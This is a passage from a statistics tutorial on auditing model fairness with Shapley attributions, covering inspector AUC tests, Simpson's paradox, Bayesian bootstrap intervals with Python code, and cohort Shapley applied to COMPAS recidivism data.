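Two groups can have the same average attributions but differ in how the attributions are spread. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, compared the distributions of attributions for race between African American and white defendants with the same actual outcome. They lacked access to the COMPAS model, so they trained a substitute on the COMPAS data. They measured the difference between the groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one group's values would have to move to match the other's. It was 0.100 for defendants who did not reoffend and 0.110 for those who did. When they shuffled race at random, the distances fell to about 0.01.

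The shuffled version is a useful baseline, but looking only at the protected attribute's attributions is risky. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the protected attribute is the square of another feature. The model uses the other feature and ignores the protected attribute. The protected attribute's attributions are all zero, even with conditional removal, but the predictions are still statistically dependent on it.

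Mougan and colleagues instead compare the attributions of all the other features jointly. They say a model achieves "equal treatment" if a person's full list of attributions is statistically independent of their group. This implies demographic parity in the strict sense that predictions have the same distribution in every group, because a prediction is the sum of its attributions and a constant.

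To test for it, the auditor trains a second classifier, called an inspector, to guess people's groups from their attributions. The auditor trains the inspector on one part of the data and measures its AUC on another. The AUC is the probability that the inspector gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. If the attributions are independent of the group, the true AUC is 0.5 for any inspector, so an AUC significantly different from 0.5 is evidence that the attributions depend on the group. For the significance test, the researchers prefer the Brunner–Munzel test, which doesn't require the two groups' scores to have distributions of the same shape.

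In a simulation with 10,000 people, one input was correlated with the group but did not affect the outcome. An inspector trained on the raw inputs could tell the groups apart, which was a false alarm. The inspector trained on attributions stayed near 0.5, or chance level, because the model had learned not to use that input. In comparisons of pairs of racial groups in US census data about income, inspectors trained on attributions distinguished the groups better than inspectors trained on predictions alone, and education was a prominent source of the difference.

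An AUC near 0.5 does not prove equal treatment, because the inspector may be too simple to detect a difference. The main experiments used logistic regression, which only adds up the separate effect of each attribution. It would fail on the researchers' own example, in which the model outputs 0 for one group and −1 or +1 for the other, and only the combination of the two features reveals the group. An inspector made of decision trees could detect that combination.

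The AUC also doesn't measure how large a difference is. In a linear example, Mougan and colleagues show that the inspector's coefficient for a feature is inversely proportional to the model's coefficient. If the lender halves the weight on postcode, the inspector's coefficient doubles, and the groups remain just as easy to tell apart. A feature that moves predictions by a tenth of a percentage point can therefore produce an AUC close to 1. An auditor who gets a high AUC should check the attribution gaps to see whether the difference is large enough to matter.

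A similar problem affects the comparison of marginal and conditional attributions. For one pair of groups, the AUC on the income task was 0.736 with either version, and the two versions agreed just as closely on three other tasks. But the model and the inspector were both linear, so the two versions were different linear mixtures of the same inputs, and the inspector can usually undo the mixing. The agreement may not hold for other kinds of model.

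The "equal treatment" test cannot show as much as its name implies. Mougan and colleagues motivate it with blind peer review, in which reviewers judge papers without knowing the authors' countries. Suppose British papers are longer than German ones on average and reviewers prefer short papers. The reviewers apply the same standard to every paper, but the attributions for length differ between the countries, so the review fails the test.

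### Comparing people within levels of a control variable

Two groups can also have equal averages but differ among people who are otherwise comparable. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of refusal for large loans and 40% for small ones in group A, and 16% and 46% in group B. If half of group A and 70% of group B apply for large loans, both groups have an average predicted risk of 25%, yet group B's is 6 points higher for loans of either size. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship disappears or reverses when subgroups are combined.

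Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, looked for this pattern in 157,269 New York mortgage applications from 2017. All the applications had met the standards of federal housing programmes, but lenders declined about 6% of them. The researchers divided the loans at the median amount, trained separate models on the two halves and calculated each feature's share of total importance. The shares for race were as follows:

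| Model | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| Random forest | 3% | 1% | 91% |

They conclude that the random forest looks fair overall but is biased for larger loans, which they describe as a case of Simpson's paradox. The logistic regression looks biased in both the full data and the larger loans.

There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion, despite the jump from 3% to 91%. The three figures for the random forest come from three different models, so they don't show that the model trained on all loans treats anyone differently. They are also unsigned shares of importance, which could be large even if the average predictions for Black and white applicants were close. The shares also seem unstable, since gender accounts for 25% of importance in the forest trained on all loans but only 0.3% and 2% in the forests trained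 on the two halves.

The significance test doesn't help either. Giudici and Neelakantan correlate the ranking of the six features for smaller loans with their ranking for larger loans, and get −0.08 for logistic regression and 0.02 for the random forest. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, yet they take the first as evidence of a significant difference between the halves and the second as evidence of none. With only six features, the test could detect only an almost perfect correlation, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the rankings differ.

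An auditor can avoid most of these problems by keeping the lender's model fixed and calculating signed attribution gaps separately for smaller and larger loans. Begley and colleagues show that the gaps within each level of a control variable again sum to the difference in average predictions at that level. They call the corresponding criterion conditional demographic parity. The control variable should be something the lender may fairly use to make different decisions. If a lender steers members of one group towards certain loans, comparing people within loan types will hide the effect of the steering.

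### Choosing among the methods

An auditor who has outcome records and SHAP values for the lender's decisions can start with the gaps among people with the same outcome, since these need only a different average of existing numbers. The other methods answer different questions and require more data or more access to the model:

| Fairness question | What to calculate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
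| Do the groups get the same average prediction? | Attribution gaps over everyone | A model the auditor can query |
| Does the model make more errors in one group? | Attribution gaps for the decision among people with the same outcome | Outcome records |
| Are flags equally reliable in both groups? | Shapley values with predictive value as the metric | Outcome records and new decisions for many sets of features |
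| How would the gap depend on the features used to build the model? | Two-stage Shapley values | Outcome records, training data and retraining |
| Do the attributions differ in ways that averages miss? | The AUC of an inspector, together with the attribution gaps | Enough people to train and test the inspector |
| Does the gap remain among comparable people? | Attribution gaps within each level of a control variable | A justifiable control variable and enough people at each level |

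## Putting an interval on a group difference with the Bayesian bootstrap

Attribution gaps depend partly on which people happen to be in the table, especially when a group is small. The Bayesian bootstrap estimates how much by giving those people random weights and recalculating the gaps.

### The procedure

The auditor computes everyone's attributions once and leaves them unchanged. Each draw of the Bayesian bootstrap then has four steps:

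1. For every person, draw a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Within each group, divide each person's number by the group's total, which gives weights that sum to one.
3. In each group, take the weighted average of the attributions.
4. Subtract one group's average from the other's.

After several thousand draws, the auditor sorts the resulting gaps. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% credible interval.

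About 63% of the numbers from this exponential distribution are below 1 and about 5% are above 3, so in a typical draw most people count for less than usual and a few count for much more.

The whole procedure takes a few lines of Python. Here `phi_A` and `phi_B` hold the two groups' attributions, with a row for each person and a column for each feature:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

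def weighted_means(phi, draws=4000):
    g = rng.exponential(1.0, size=(draws, len(phi)))
    return (g @ phi) / g.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)

gap = weighted_means(phi_A) - weighted_means(phi_B)
low, high = np.quantile(gap, [0.025, 0.975], axis=0)
prob_positive = (gap > 0).mean(axis=0)
```

The code uses the same weights for every feature, so the sum identity holds within each draw, but not for the ends of the intervals, because different features' gaps reach their extremes in different draws. An auditor who wants an interval for the total gap, or for the difference between two features' gaps, should calculate that quantity in each draw and then take the quantiles.

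The same rule applies to the two groups. In an example for the R package bayesboot, Bååth (2016) compared the heights of winning US presidential candidates with those of their opponents by subtracting one group's draws from the other's, and found some evidence that winners were a couple of centimetres taller. Checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap is too strict a test. If both groups' averages are equally uncertain, the intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are about 3.9 standard deviations apart, but the interval for the difference excludes zero at about 2.8.

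Mase and colleagues used 1,000 draws for their group averages. With 1,000 draws, each end of a 95% interval varies from one run to the next by about 8% of the posterior standard deviation. With 4,000 draws, it varies by about 4%. More draws make the interval more stable but not narrower.

### One draw by hand

Suppose group A has six people, and the attributions of late payments to their predicted risk of default are 0.10, 0.04, 0.12, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.06. The plain average is 0.070, or 7 percentage points. In one draw, the exponential numbers come out as follows, with a total of 6.0:

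| Person | Attribution | Exponential number | Weight | Weight × attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.333 | 0.0400 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.200 | 0.0160 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | 6.0 | 1.000 | 0.0820 |

The weighted average is 0.082. It is higher than the plain average mainly because person 3, who has the largest attribution, happened to get a third of the weight. In another draw person 4 might get the most weight, and the average would fall.

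The comparison group, B, has 400 people, whose attributions average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the weighted average in group B is 0.012 in the same draw, the gap for that draw is 0.082 − 0.012 = 0.070. The gap in the actual data, where everyone counts equally, is 0.060.

### The model behind the weights

Rubin (1981) presented the method in *The Bayesian Bootstrap* as the Bayesian counterpart of the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data. A prior distribution describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and a posterior distribution describes what is plausible afterwards. The method's random weights are draws from a posterior distribution.

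Dividing exponential numbers by their total gives weights with a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution. This means that every set of *n* positive weights that sum to one is equally likely. The reason lies in the joint density of *n* independent exponential numbers *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ:

$$e^{-g_1}\, e^{-g_2} \cdots e^{-g_n} = e^{-(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n)}$$

The density depends only on the total, so for any given total, all ways of splitting it among the *n* people are equally likely. Dividing by the total keeps only the split.

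These weights follow from a simple model of the population. Suppose that attributions in the group can take only certain values, and that an unknown share *p*ⱼ of the population has the *j*-th value. If *n*ⱼ people in the data have that value, the probability of the data is proportional to the product of the terms *p*ⱼ^{*n*ⱼ}. Rubin's prior, as Clyde and Lee, in *Bagging and the Bayesian Bootstrap*, set it out, is proportional to the product of the terms 1/*p*ⱼ. Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

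$$\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j} \times \prod_j p_j^{-1} = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j - 1}$$

If everyone has a different attribution, every *n*ⱼ is 1 and all the exponents are zero. The posterior density is then constant, so the posterior is a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution. A person's weight in one draw is a plausible value for the share of the population with that person's attribution. If several people have the same attribution, the auditor can still draw one weight per person, because the sum of their weights follows the posterior distribution for the share of the population with that attribution.

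A value that nobody in the data has gets an exponent of −1, so the density rises sharply as the value's share approaches zero. Aitkin (2008), in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, notes that this effectively rules the value out in advance. Using the model therefore means assuming that the data already contain every attribution possible in the population.

Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the same weights from a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over entire distributions. The prior starts from a guess about the distribution and counts that guess as α extra people. With *n* real people in the data, the guess has a share of α/(α + *n*) in the expected posterior distribution. As α shrinks to zero, only the real people remain, and their weights become Dirichlet(1, …, 1). A Dirichlet process with α close to zero mostly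 produces distributions with nearly all their probability on a single value, which no auditor would expect of attributions. Lopes and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the limit as a principled prior under which the distribution could be anything. Once the data are in, the prior matters mainly because it leaves no probability for unobserved values.

Rubin was more cautious about the method. He wrote that it and the ordinary bootstrap both rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions", and that nobody should use either without considering whether those assumptions are reasonable. Aitkin quotes two of his questions. Is it reasonable to assume that the data already contain every possible value? And shouldn't values that are close together have similar probabilities? The model lets the probabilities vary independently, except that they must all sum to one.

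The second question is less serious for an average. Moving some probability from an attribution of 0.08 to one of 0.081 hardly changes the average, so it makes little difference whether the model smooths over neighbouring values. Aitkin describes a smoothed version, which Banks proposed in 1988. It spreads each observed value's probability over the gap between that value and the next lower one, but still assigns no probability outside the sample's range.

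Missing extreme values can matter a great deal. If one in 20 members of group A has a severe payment record with an attribution of 0.80, and the other members average 0.07, the true group average is about 0.107. A random sample of six has a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of including no one with such a record. Reweighting the six people above cannot produce an average over 0.12, and even reaching 0.107 would require nearly all the weight to fall on the one or two people with the highest attributions.

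The same assumption can give an interval with no width. If a lender has flagged none of the 12 people in a group who repaid, every reweighting gives a false positive rate of exactly zero. The auditor can't conclude from this that the lender will never flag a repayer from that group.

Aitkin tested whether a less peculiar prior would do better. He drew 1,000 samples of 40 families from a real population of 648 and calculated a 95% interval for average income from each. The Bayesian bootstrap interval contained the true average 92.7% of the time. With a prior that gave some probability to incomes nobody in the sample had reported, the figure was 92.5% and the intervals were slightly longer. That difference is too small to matter, so the more reasonable-looking prior brought no improvement. An ordinary interval based on the *t* distribution came closest to 95%, at 94.5%. These results suggest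 that the Bayesian bootstrap's assumption does little harm to an average when the group has a few dozen people and no extreme values, although the intervals are a little too narrow and become more so in smaller groups.

### Calculating the width without simulation

For an average, the posterior variance has a simple formula, so an auditor can check the simulation or skip it. Lopes and colleagues give the mean and variance of a single weight:

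$$\mathrm{E}[w_i] = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_i) = \frac{n-1}{n^2(n+1)}$$

Because the weights always sum to one, their sum has zero variance. That fixes the covariance of any two weights at

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, w_k) = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w_i)}{n-1} = -\frac{1}{n^2(n+1)}$$

It is negative because extra weight for one person leaves less for the others. Now write each person's attribution as the group's plain average plus a deviation *d*ᵢ. The weighted average is the plain average plus the sum of *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, so only that sum varies:

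$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i d_i\Bigr) = \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\sum_i d_i^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, w_k)\sum_{i \neq k} d_i d_k$$

The deviations sum to zero, which makes the last sum equal to minus the sum of squares. The two terms then combine into

$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i d_i\Bigr) = \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n+1)}$$

In group A, the deviations are 0.03, −0.03, 0.05, −0.05, 0.01 and −0.01, and their squares sum to 0.0070. Dividing by 6 × 7 gives a posterior variance of 0.000167 and a standard deviation of 0.0129. In group B, the average squared deviation is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the posterior variance is 0.0025/401 and the standard deviation is 0.0025.

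The weights in the two groups are independent, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances. Its standard deviation is √(0.0129² + 0.0025²) = 0.0131. If the posterior is close to a normal distribution, the 95% interval is

$$0.060 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0131 \approx 0.034 \text{ to } 0.086$$

The late-payment gap is therefore plausibly anywhere between 3 and 9 percentage points. The six people in group A account for 96% of the variance. Even unlimited data on group B would narrow the interval only from ±0.0258 to ±0.0253. To halve group A's standard deviation, the auditor would need about 27 people instead of six, assuming their attributions were as spread out as those of the current six.

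The textbook standard error of an average divides the sum of squares by *n*(*n* − 1), where the Bayesian bootstrap divides by *n*(*n* + 1). For group A, the textbook formula gives 0.0153, and the Bayesian bootstrap's figure is 15% smaller. With 400 people, it would be only 0.25% smaller.

The normal approximation works well here because the six attributions lie symmetrically around their average, but skewed data shift the interval. One of Aitkin's samples of 40 families had an average income of $6,710 in 1962 dollars. The formula gives a posterior standard deviation of about $345, so the normal approximation runs from about $6,030 to $7,390. Aitkin's simulated interval was $6,060 to $7,420, slightly higher at both ends because a few families had much larger incomes than the rest. Simulation captures this skew, which is the main reason to prefer it to the formula. The weights also work for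 statistics that have no simple formula, such as a weighted median.

### Comparison with the ordinary bootstrap

Bradley Efron introduced the ordinary bootstrap in 1979. It draws *n* people from the data with replacement, so some people appear several times in a resample and others not at all. This also gives people random weights, but each weight can only be 0, 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on.

Both methods give each person an average weight of 1/*n*. Clyde and Lee point out that the variance of the weights is (*n* + 1)/*n* times as large in the ordinary bootstrap. For group A, the ordinary bootstrap gives a standard deviation of 0.0139, compared with 0.0129 from the Bayesian bootstrap. The two methods agree almost exactly in large groups, and Lopes and colleagues cite a proof that both approach the same normal distribution for smooth statistics such as averages.

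The methods differ more when a group is very small. Suppose the auditor resamples *N* people from the whole table, and *m* of the people in the table belong to the small group. Each pick misses that group with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, so the chance that the whole resample misses it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-m}$$

The chance that a resample includes no one from a group is about 5% for a group of three and 37% for a group of one. For the six people in group A it is only 0.25%, but about ten of 4,000 resamples would still leave the group without an average. Software may stop with an error or discard those resamples without warning. The problem becomes more common when the auditor compares only people with the same outcome, because the groups are then smaller.

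The Bayesian bootstrap draws its weights from an exponential distribution, so every weight is greater than zero and no one is left out. Mase and colleagues can therefore put an interval on a single defendant's attributions.

An auditor who prefers the ordinary bootstrap can resample within each group, as Amri-Jouidel and colleagues did in their census example. This keeps every group in each resample but can still leave out individual members. In a group of three people, one resample in nine consists of the same person three times. Ignoring order, there are only ten different resamples, so the quantiles can take only a few values. A group of six has 462. Clyde and Lee add that some statistics, including standard deviations and correlations, are not well defined when a resample contains only one distinct person.

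Keeping everyone in the calculation doesn't add information. In a group of three, the Bayesian bootstrap gives one person more than 90% of the weight in about 3% of draws. Every weighted average it produces lies between the smallest and largest of the three attributions.

### Reading the interval

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior distribution. Given the data and the model behind the weights, the population's attribution gap has a 95% probability of lying between 0.034 and 0.086. By contrast, if someone repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, use the term "confidence intervals" for their Bayesian bootstrap results. The wording matters little in large groups, where the two kinds of interval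 nearly coincide, but in small groups an auditor should not assume that credible intervals will contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples.

The auditor estimates the posterior probability that the gap is above zero as the share of draws with a positive gap. In the example, this share is practically 100%, because group A's weighted average cannot fall below its smallest attribution, 0.02, and group B's average would have to rise by four standard deviations to reach 0.02. This near-certainty comes partly from the assumption that nobody in group A's population has an attribution below 0.02, and six people are weak evidence for that.

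The probability of a positive gap also doesn't reflect the gap's size. With enough data, it approaches 100% for any true gap above zero, even a tenth of a percentage point. A more useful measure is the share of draws above the smallest gap that would matter in practice. This gives a probability of about 78% for a threshold of 5 percentage points and about 99% for a threshold of 3 points. The auditor should set the threshold before looking at the draws.

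Zero is also a poor dividing line between fair and unfair because whether an interval includes it can depend on how the interval is computed. For the lender in the confusion tables, the false positive rate is 16.7 percentage points higher in group B (5 of 20 repayers) than in group A (25 of 300). The variance formula, applied to flags coded as 0 or 1, gives this difference a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The normal approximation then gives a 95% interval of −2 to 35 points for group B's rate minus group A's, which includes zero. But the posterior for group B's rate is skewed, and the interval from the actual quantiles runs from just above zero to about 37 points. The probability that group B has the higher rate is about 98%. An auditor who reported only whether the interval included zero would reach opposite conclusions from the same 320 people, depending on the method. Under both intervals,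 group B's rate is probably higher, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The posterior describes the population that the people in the table represent. If the table holds every applicant from last year and the auditor wants to know only what happened to them, there is no sampling uncertainty, and the calculated gap is the answer. The interval is relevant only if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about future applicants and those applicants resemble last year's.

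Some cases fall in between, where the table holds a substantial part of a limited population, such as 300 of the 400 people a lender scored. Aitkin adapts the method by using each set of random weights to simulate values for the people missing from the sample, then averaging these with the known values. The interval narrows as fewer people are missing and shrinks to a single point when none are. The adjustment made little difference for his samples of 40 families out of 648.

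The interval is also computed with the lender's model and everyone's attributions held fixed, so it leaves out any uncertainty from training the model or computing the attributions. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) instead places a posterior on the parameters of linear and generalised linear models and studies the resulting posterior of the fairness measure, so its credible intervals reflect uncertainty about the fitted model. Two audits can therefore both report a "95% credible interval" for unfairness but measure different kinds of uncertainty. An auditor should state what varied between draws and what stayed fixed.

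## Auditing for an attribute the model never used: the COMPAS case

SHAP with marginal removal always gives an unused feature an attribution of zero, so it cannot reveal redlining, in which a lender turns down applicants from neighbourhoods where mostly Black people live. SHAP would assign the resulting gap to postcode, and the attributions alone would not show how closely postcode correlates with race.

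The auditor may also have no access to the model. US courts use COMPAS scores, but a private company owns the formula, so outside researchers have only the scores. SHAP requires running the model on new inputs, which they can't do. Cohort Shapley works from a list of scores and can attribute part of a score to race, even though the model never used it.

### How cohort Shapley works

Unlike SHAP, cohort Shapley changes nobody's values. It starts with everyone in the data and reveals the features of one target person one at a time, each time keeping only the people who resemble the target on the revealed feature. The average prediction among the remaining people shifts at each step, and the feature just revealed gets the credit for the shift. The calculation has four steps:

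1. **Similarity.** For each feature, decide who counts as similar to the target. For a yes/no feature, this usually means having the same value. For age, it could mean being within five years of the target or in the same age band.
2. **Cohorts.** For every set of features *S*, find the people who are similar to the target on all the features in *S*. This is the cohort *C*ₜ(*S*). When *S* is empty, the cohort is everyone.
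3. **Cohort means.** Average the predictions in each cohort. This average is the value function.
4. **Orders.** Apply the Shapley formula, which averages each feature's credit over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

In symbols, with *ŷ*ᵢ for the prediction for person *i*, the value function for target *t* is

$$v_t(S) = \frac{1}{|C_t(S)|} \sum_{i \in C_t(S)} \hat y_i$$

A cohort is never empty because it always includes the target. When every feature is categorical and similarity means an exact match, cohort Shapley is conditional SHAP calculated directly from the rows of the table. Race can be one of the features even if the model never received it.

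### An example with eight people

Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with eight people, one for each combination of three yes/no features. One model computes *f*₁ = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ and ignores the third feature. Another computes *f*₂ = *x*₁*x*₂(1 − *x*₃), which is 1 for person 7 and 0 for everyone else.

| Person | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *f*₁ | *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
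| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

They then suppose that person 7's combination is impossible and repeat the calculation without that person. For the first model, the cohort means are as follows:

| Features revealed | Cohort | Mean of *f*₁ | Mean without person 7 |
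|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| *x*₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −1 |
| *x*₂ | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x*₃ | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | 1, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| *x*₂, *x*₃ | 1, 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With all eight people, the mean prediction starts at −1/2. Revealing *x*₁ moves it to −1, then revealing *x*₂ moves it to 0, and revealing *x*₃ leaves it there. The credits are −1/2, +1 and 0. Every other order gives the same credits, so these are the attributions. They sum to 1/2, the difference between the target's prediction of 0 and the starting mean of −1/2.

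Without person 7, the third feature gets a nonzero attribution even though the model still ignores it. Revealing *x*₃ first raises the mean by 2/21, from −3/7 to −1/3, while revealing it later doesn't change the mean. It comes first in two of the six orders, so its attribution is 2/63, or about 0.03. The other two attributions become −0.55 and 0.95. Removing person 7 makes the third feature slightly informative about the other two, much as race can be informative about postcode.

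The second model shows why impossible combinations matter. If person 7 cannot exist, the model predicts 0 for every real person, so all cohort means and the attributions computed from them are 0. But marginal removal combines the target's *x*₃ = 0 with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 from person 8. This recreates the impossible combination, for which the model returns 1. With the seven real people as reference data, the attributions are then 1/21 for *x*₃ and −1/42 for each of the other features, even though all seven people have the same prediction.

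The artificial rows that SHAP creates from real tables can be impossible in many ways. Mase and colleagues mention patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure, and people who finished school before they were born. A model has learned nothing about these cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Someone could also exploit artificial rows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates against real people but appears fair on the artificial rows. Cohort Shapley never uses artificial rows, so this attack has no effect on it.

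### What it needs and what it costs

Cohort Shapley never runs the model. It needs one number per person, which can be a prediction, an actual outcome or a residual. Mase and colleagues compare eight explanation methods and find that only cohort Shapley can be used when the model is unavailable.

In exchange, someone has to define similarity. Few people have exactly the same income, so the auditor must either accept a range around the target's income or divide incomes into bands. Mase and colleagues cite studies of other statistical problems in which the gains from finer divisions diminish between three and ten bands. They prefer bands chosen by people to similarity rules learned by a second opaque model, because anyone can see which people the auditor compared.

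As with SHAP, an exact calculation soon becomes too large (five features form 32 sets, but 20 form about a million), so the auditor can sample the orders instead. Small cohorts are harder to avoid. Fewer people match the target as features are added or bands get narrower, and *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* acknowledges that averages over very small cohorts may be poorly determined. Wider bands make the cohorts larger but treat quite different people as alike.

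### The COMPAS data

Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS from a questionnaire with 137 variables. Race is not one of the inputs. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them for another crime within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the scores were wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to have high scores, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than their Black counterparts to have low ones.

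Northpointe and other critics replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Both sides could cite accurate figures because, by Chouldechova's identity, a score cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups that reoffend at different rates.

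Mase and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 5,278 defendants, 3,175 Black and 2,103 white. Each defendant has five coarse features:

- number of prior arrests (0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10 or more than 10)
- age (under 25, 25–45 or over 45)
- whether the charge is a felony
- gender
- race

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. The researchers coded a score of 5 or more as 1, a prediction of reoffending, and a lower score as 0. They calculated attributions for this prediction, the actual outcome, the residual, false positives and false negatives. The residual is +1 for a false negative, −1 for a false positive and 0 for a correct prediction.

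These features allow only 120 profiles, averaging about 44 defendants each. Defendants with the same profile belong to the same cohorts and get the same attributions, even if COMPAS scored them differently. An individual's attributions explain the average for their profile, so they can't account for a score that is unusual among similar defendants.

### The race attributions

Race has by far the largest attributions. In the table, 0.01 is one percentage point:

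| Feature | Prediction, Black | Prediction, white | Outcome, Black | Outcome, white | Residual, Black | Residual, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 0.016 | −0.024 | 0.012 | −0.018 | −0.004 | 0.007 |
| Felony charge | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.002 | −0.003 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Age | 0.012 | −0.018 | 0.007 | −0.010 | −0.005 | 0.008 |
| Race | 0.067 | −0.101 | 0.032 | −0.048 | −0.035 | 0.054 |
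| Gender | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Sum | 0.098 | −0.148 | 0.054 | −0.081 | −0.044 | 0.069 |

The prediction columns differ by 0.246, and race accounts for 0.168 of that, or 68%. Mase and colleagues found that race raised the predicted value for every Black defendant and lowered it for every white defendant.

Race also has an attribution gap in the outcomes, because Black defendants in these data were rearrested more often than white defendants with similar recorded features. That gap is 0.080, less than half the gap in the predictions. The difference between the two gaps, about 0.089, is the race gap in the residual. It would be zero if the predictions followed race only as closely as the outcomes did.

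Part of the 0.168 comes from the one in five orders that reveal race first. In those orders, race is credited with the whole difference between the groups, including whatever is due to age and prior arrests. The other orders average about 0.149, so race still shifts the predictions considerably once at least one other feature is known. However, the 0.149 depends on the broad age and arrest bands.

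The false positive attributions for race are 0.022 for Black defendants and −0.033 for white defendants. They look small because they divide up the share of *all* defendants who were wrongly flagged, which is 20% of Black and 13% of white defendants. A smaller share of Black defendants in these data did not reoffend, so a smaller share could be false positives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 42% of Black and 22% of white defendants were wrongly flagged. Mase and colleagues found a stronger disadvantage for Black defendants when they restricted the calculation to this group.

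### Checking the published figures

Race is one of the five features, so each full cohort contains people of only one race, and averaging the cohort means over a racial group gives that group's own mean. The group's attributions must therefore add up exactly to its mean minus the overall mean. Readers can use this to check the published tables against independent counts.

Responsibly's *Demo*, documentation for a Python fairness toolkit, gives rates for the same 5,278 defendants. In this sample, 1,661 Black defendants reoffended and 1,829 had a score of 5 or more. The figures for white defendants are 822 and 696. These counts and the error rates give the following comparison:

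| Quantity | Black average minus overall | Sum of attributions, Black | White average minus overall | Sum of attributions, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.098 | 0.098 | −0.147 | −0.148 |
| Outcome | 0.053 | 0.054 | −0.080 | −0.081 |
| Residual | −0.045 | −0.044 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| False positive | 0.027 | 0.028 | −0.041 | −0.041 |
| False negative | −0.018 | −0.019 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

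Rounding could explain the differences, so the tables pass the check. But the text of both papers gives average residuals of −0.035 for Black defendants and 0.054 for white defendants, while the counts give −0.053 (1,661 minus 1,829, divided by 3,175) and 0.060. The values in the text match the race row of the residual table, which suggests that someone copied the attributions for race instead of the group averages.

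Both papers also misprint the definition of a false negative, describing it as a defendant who reoffended and whom COMPAS predicted would reoffend, which is a true positive. If the calculation had used this definition, the attributions would have summed to about 0.071 for Black defendants and −0.107 for white defendants. The published sums have the opposite signs and match the false negative counts, so the error is only in the printed formula.

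### Differences between men and women

Mase and colleagues also averaged the residual attributions within four groups:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,621 | 482 | 2,626 | 549 |
| Race | 0.058 | 0.042 | −0.037 | −0.031 |
| Gender | 0.023 | −0.082 | 0.018 | −0.083 |

For women of both races, gender has a larger attribution than race. Women were rearrested about 11 percentage points less often than the average defendant, but COMPAS flagged them only about 4 points less often. The gender attributions for women are −0.085 for the outcome and −0.002 for the prediction, so the predictions barely reflect the large difference in rearrest.

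The two effects combine for Black women. Their five residual attributions sum to −0.118, which corresponds to an average residual of about −0.126. COMPAS therefore flagged Black women roughly 13 percentage points more often than they reoffended. The excess for Black men was about 4 points, a difference that an audit by race alone would not show.

The race attribution gap in the predictions is 0.184 among men and 0.110 among women, and Mase and colleagues conclude that race differences are much stronger among men. In the outcomes, the gaps are 0.090 and 0.037. The gap in the predictions is therefore about twice the gap in the outcomes for men and about three times for women, so relative to the outcomes, race matters more in the predictions for women.

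### Uncertainty from the sample

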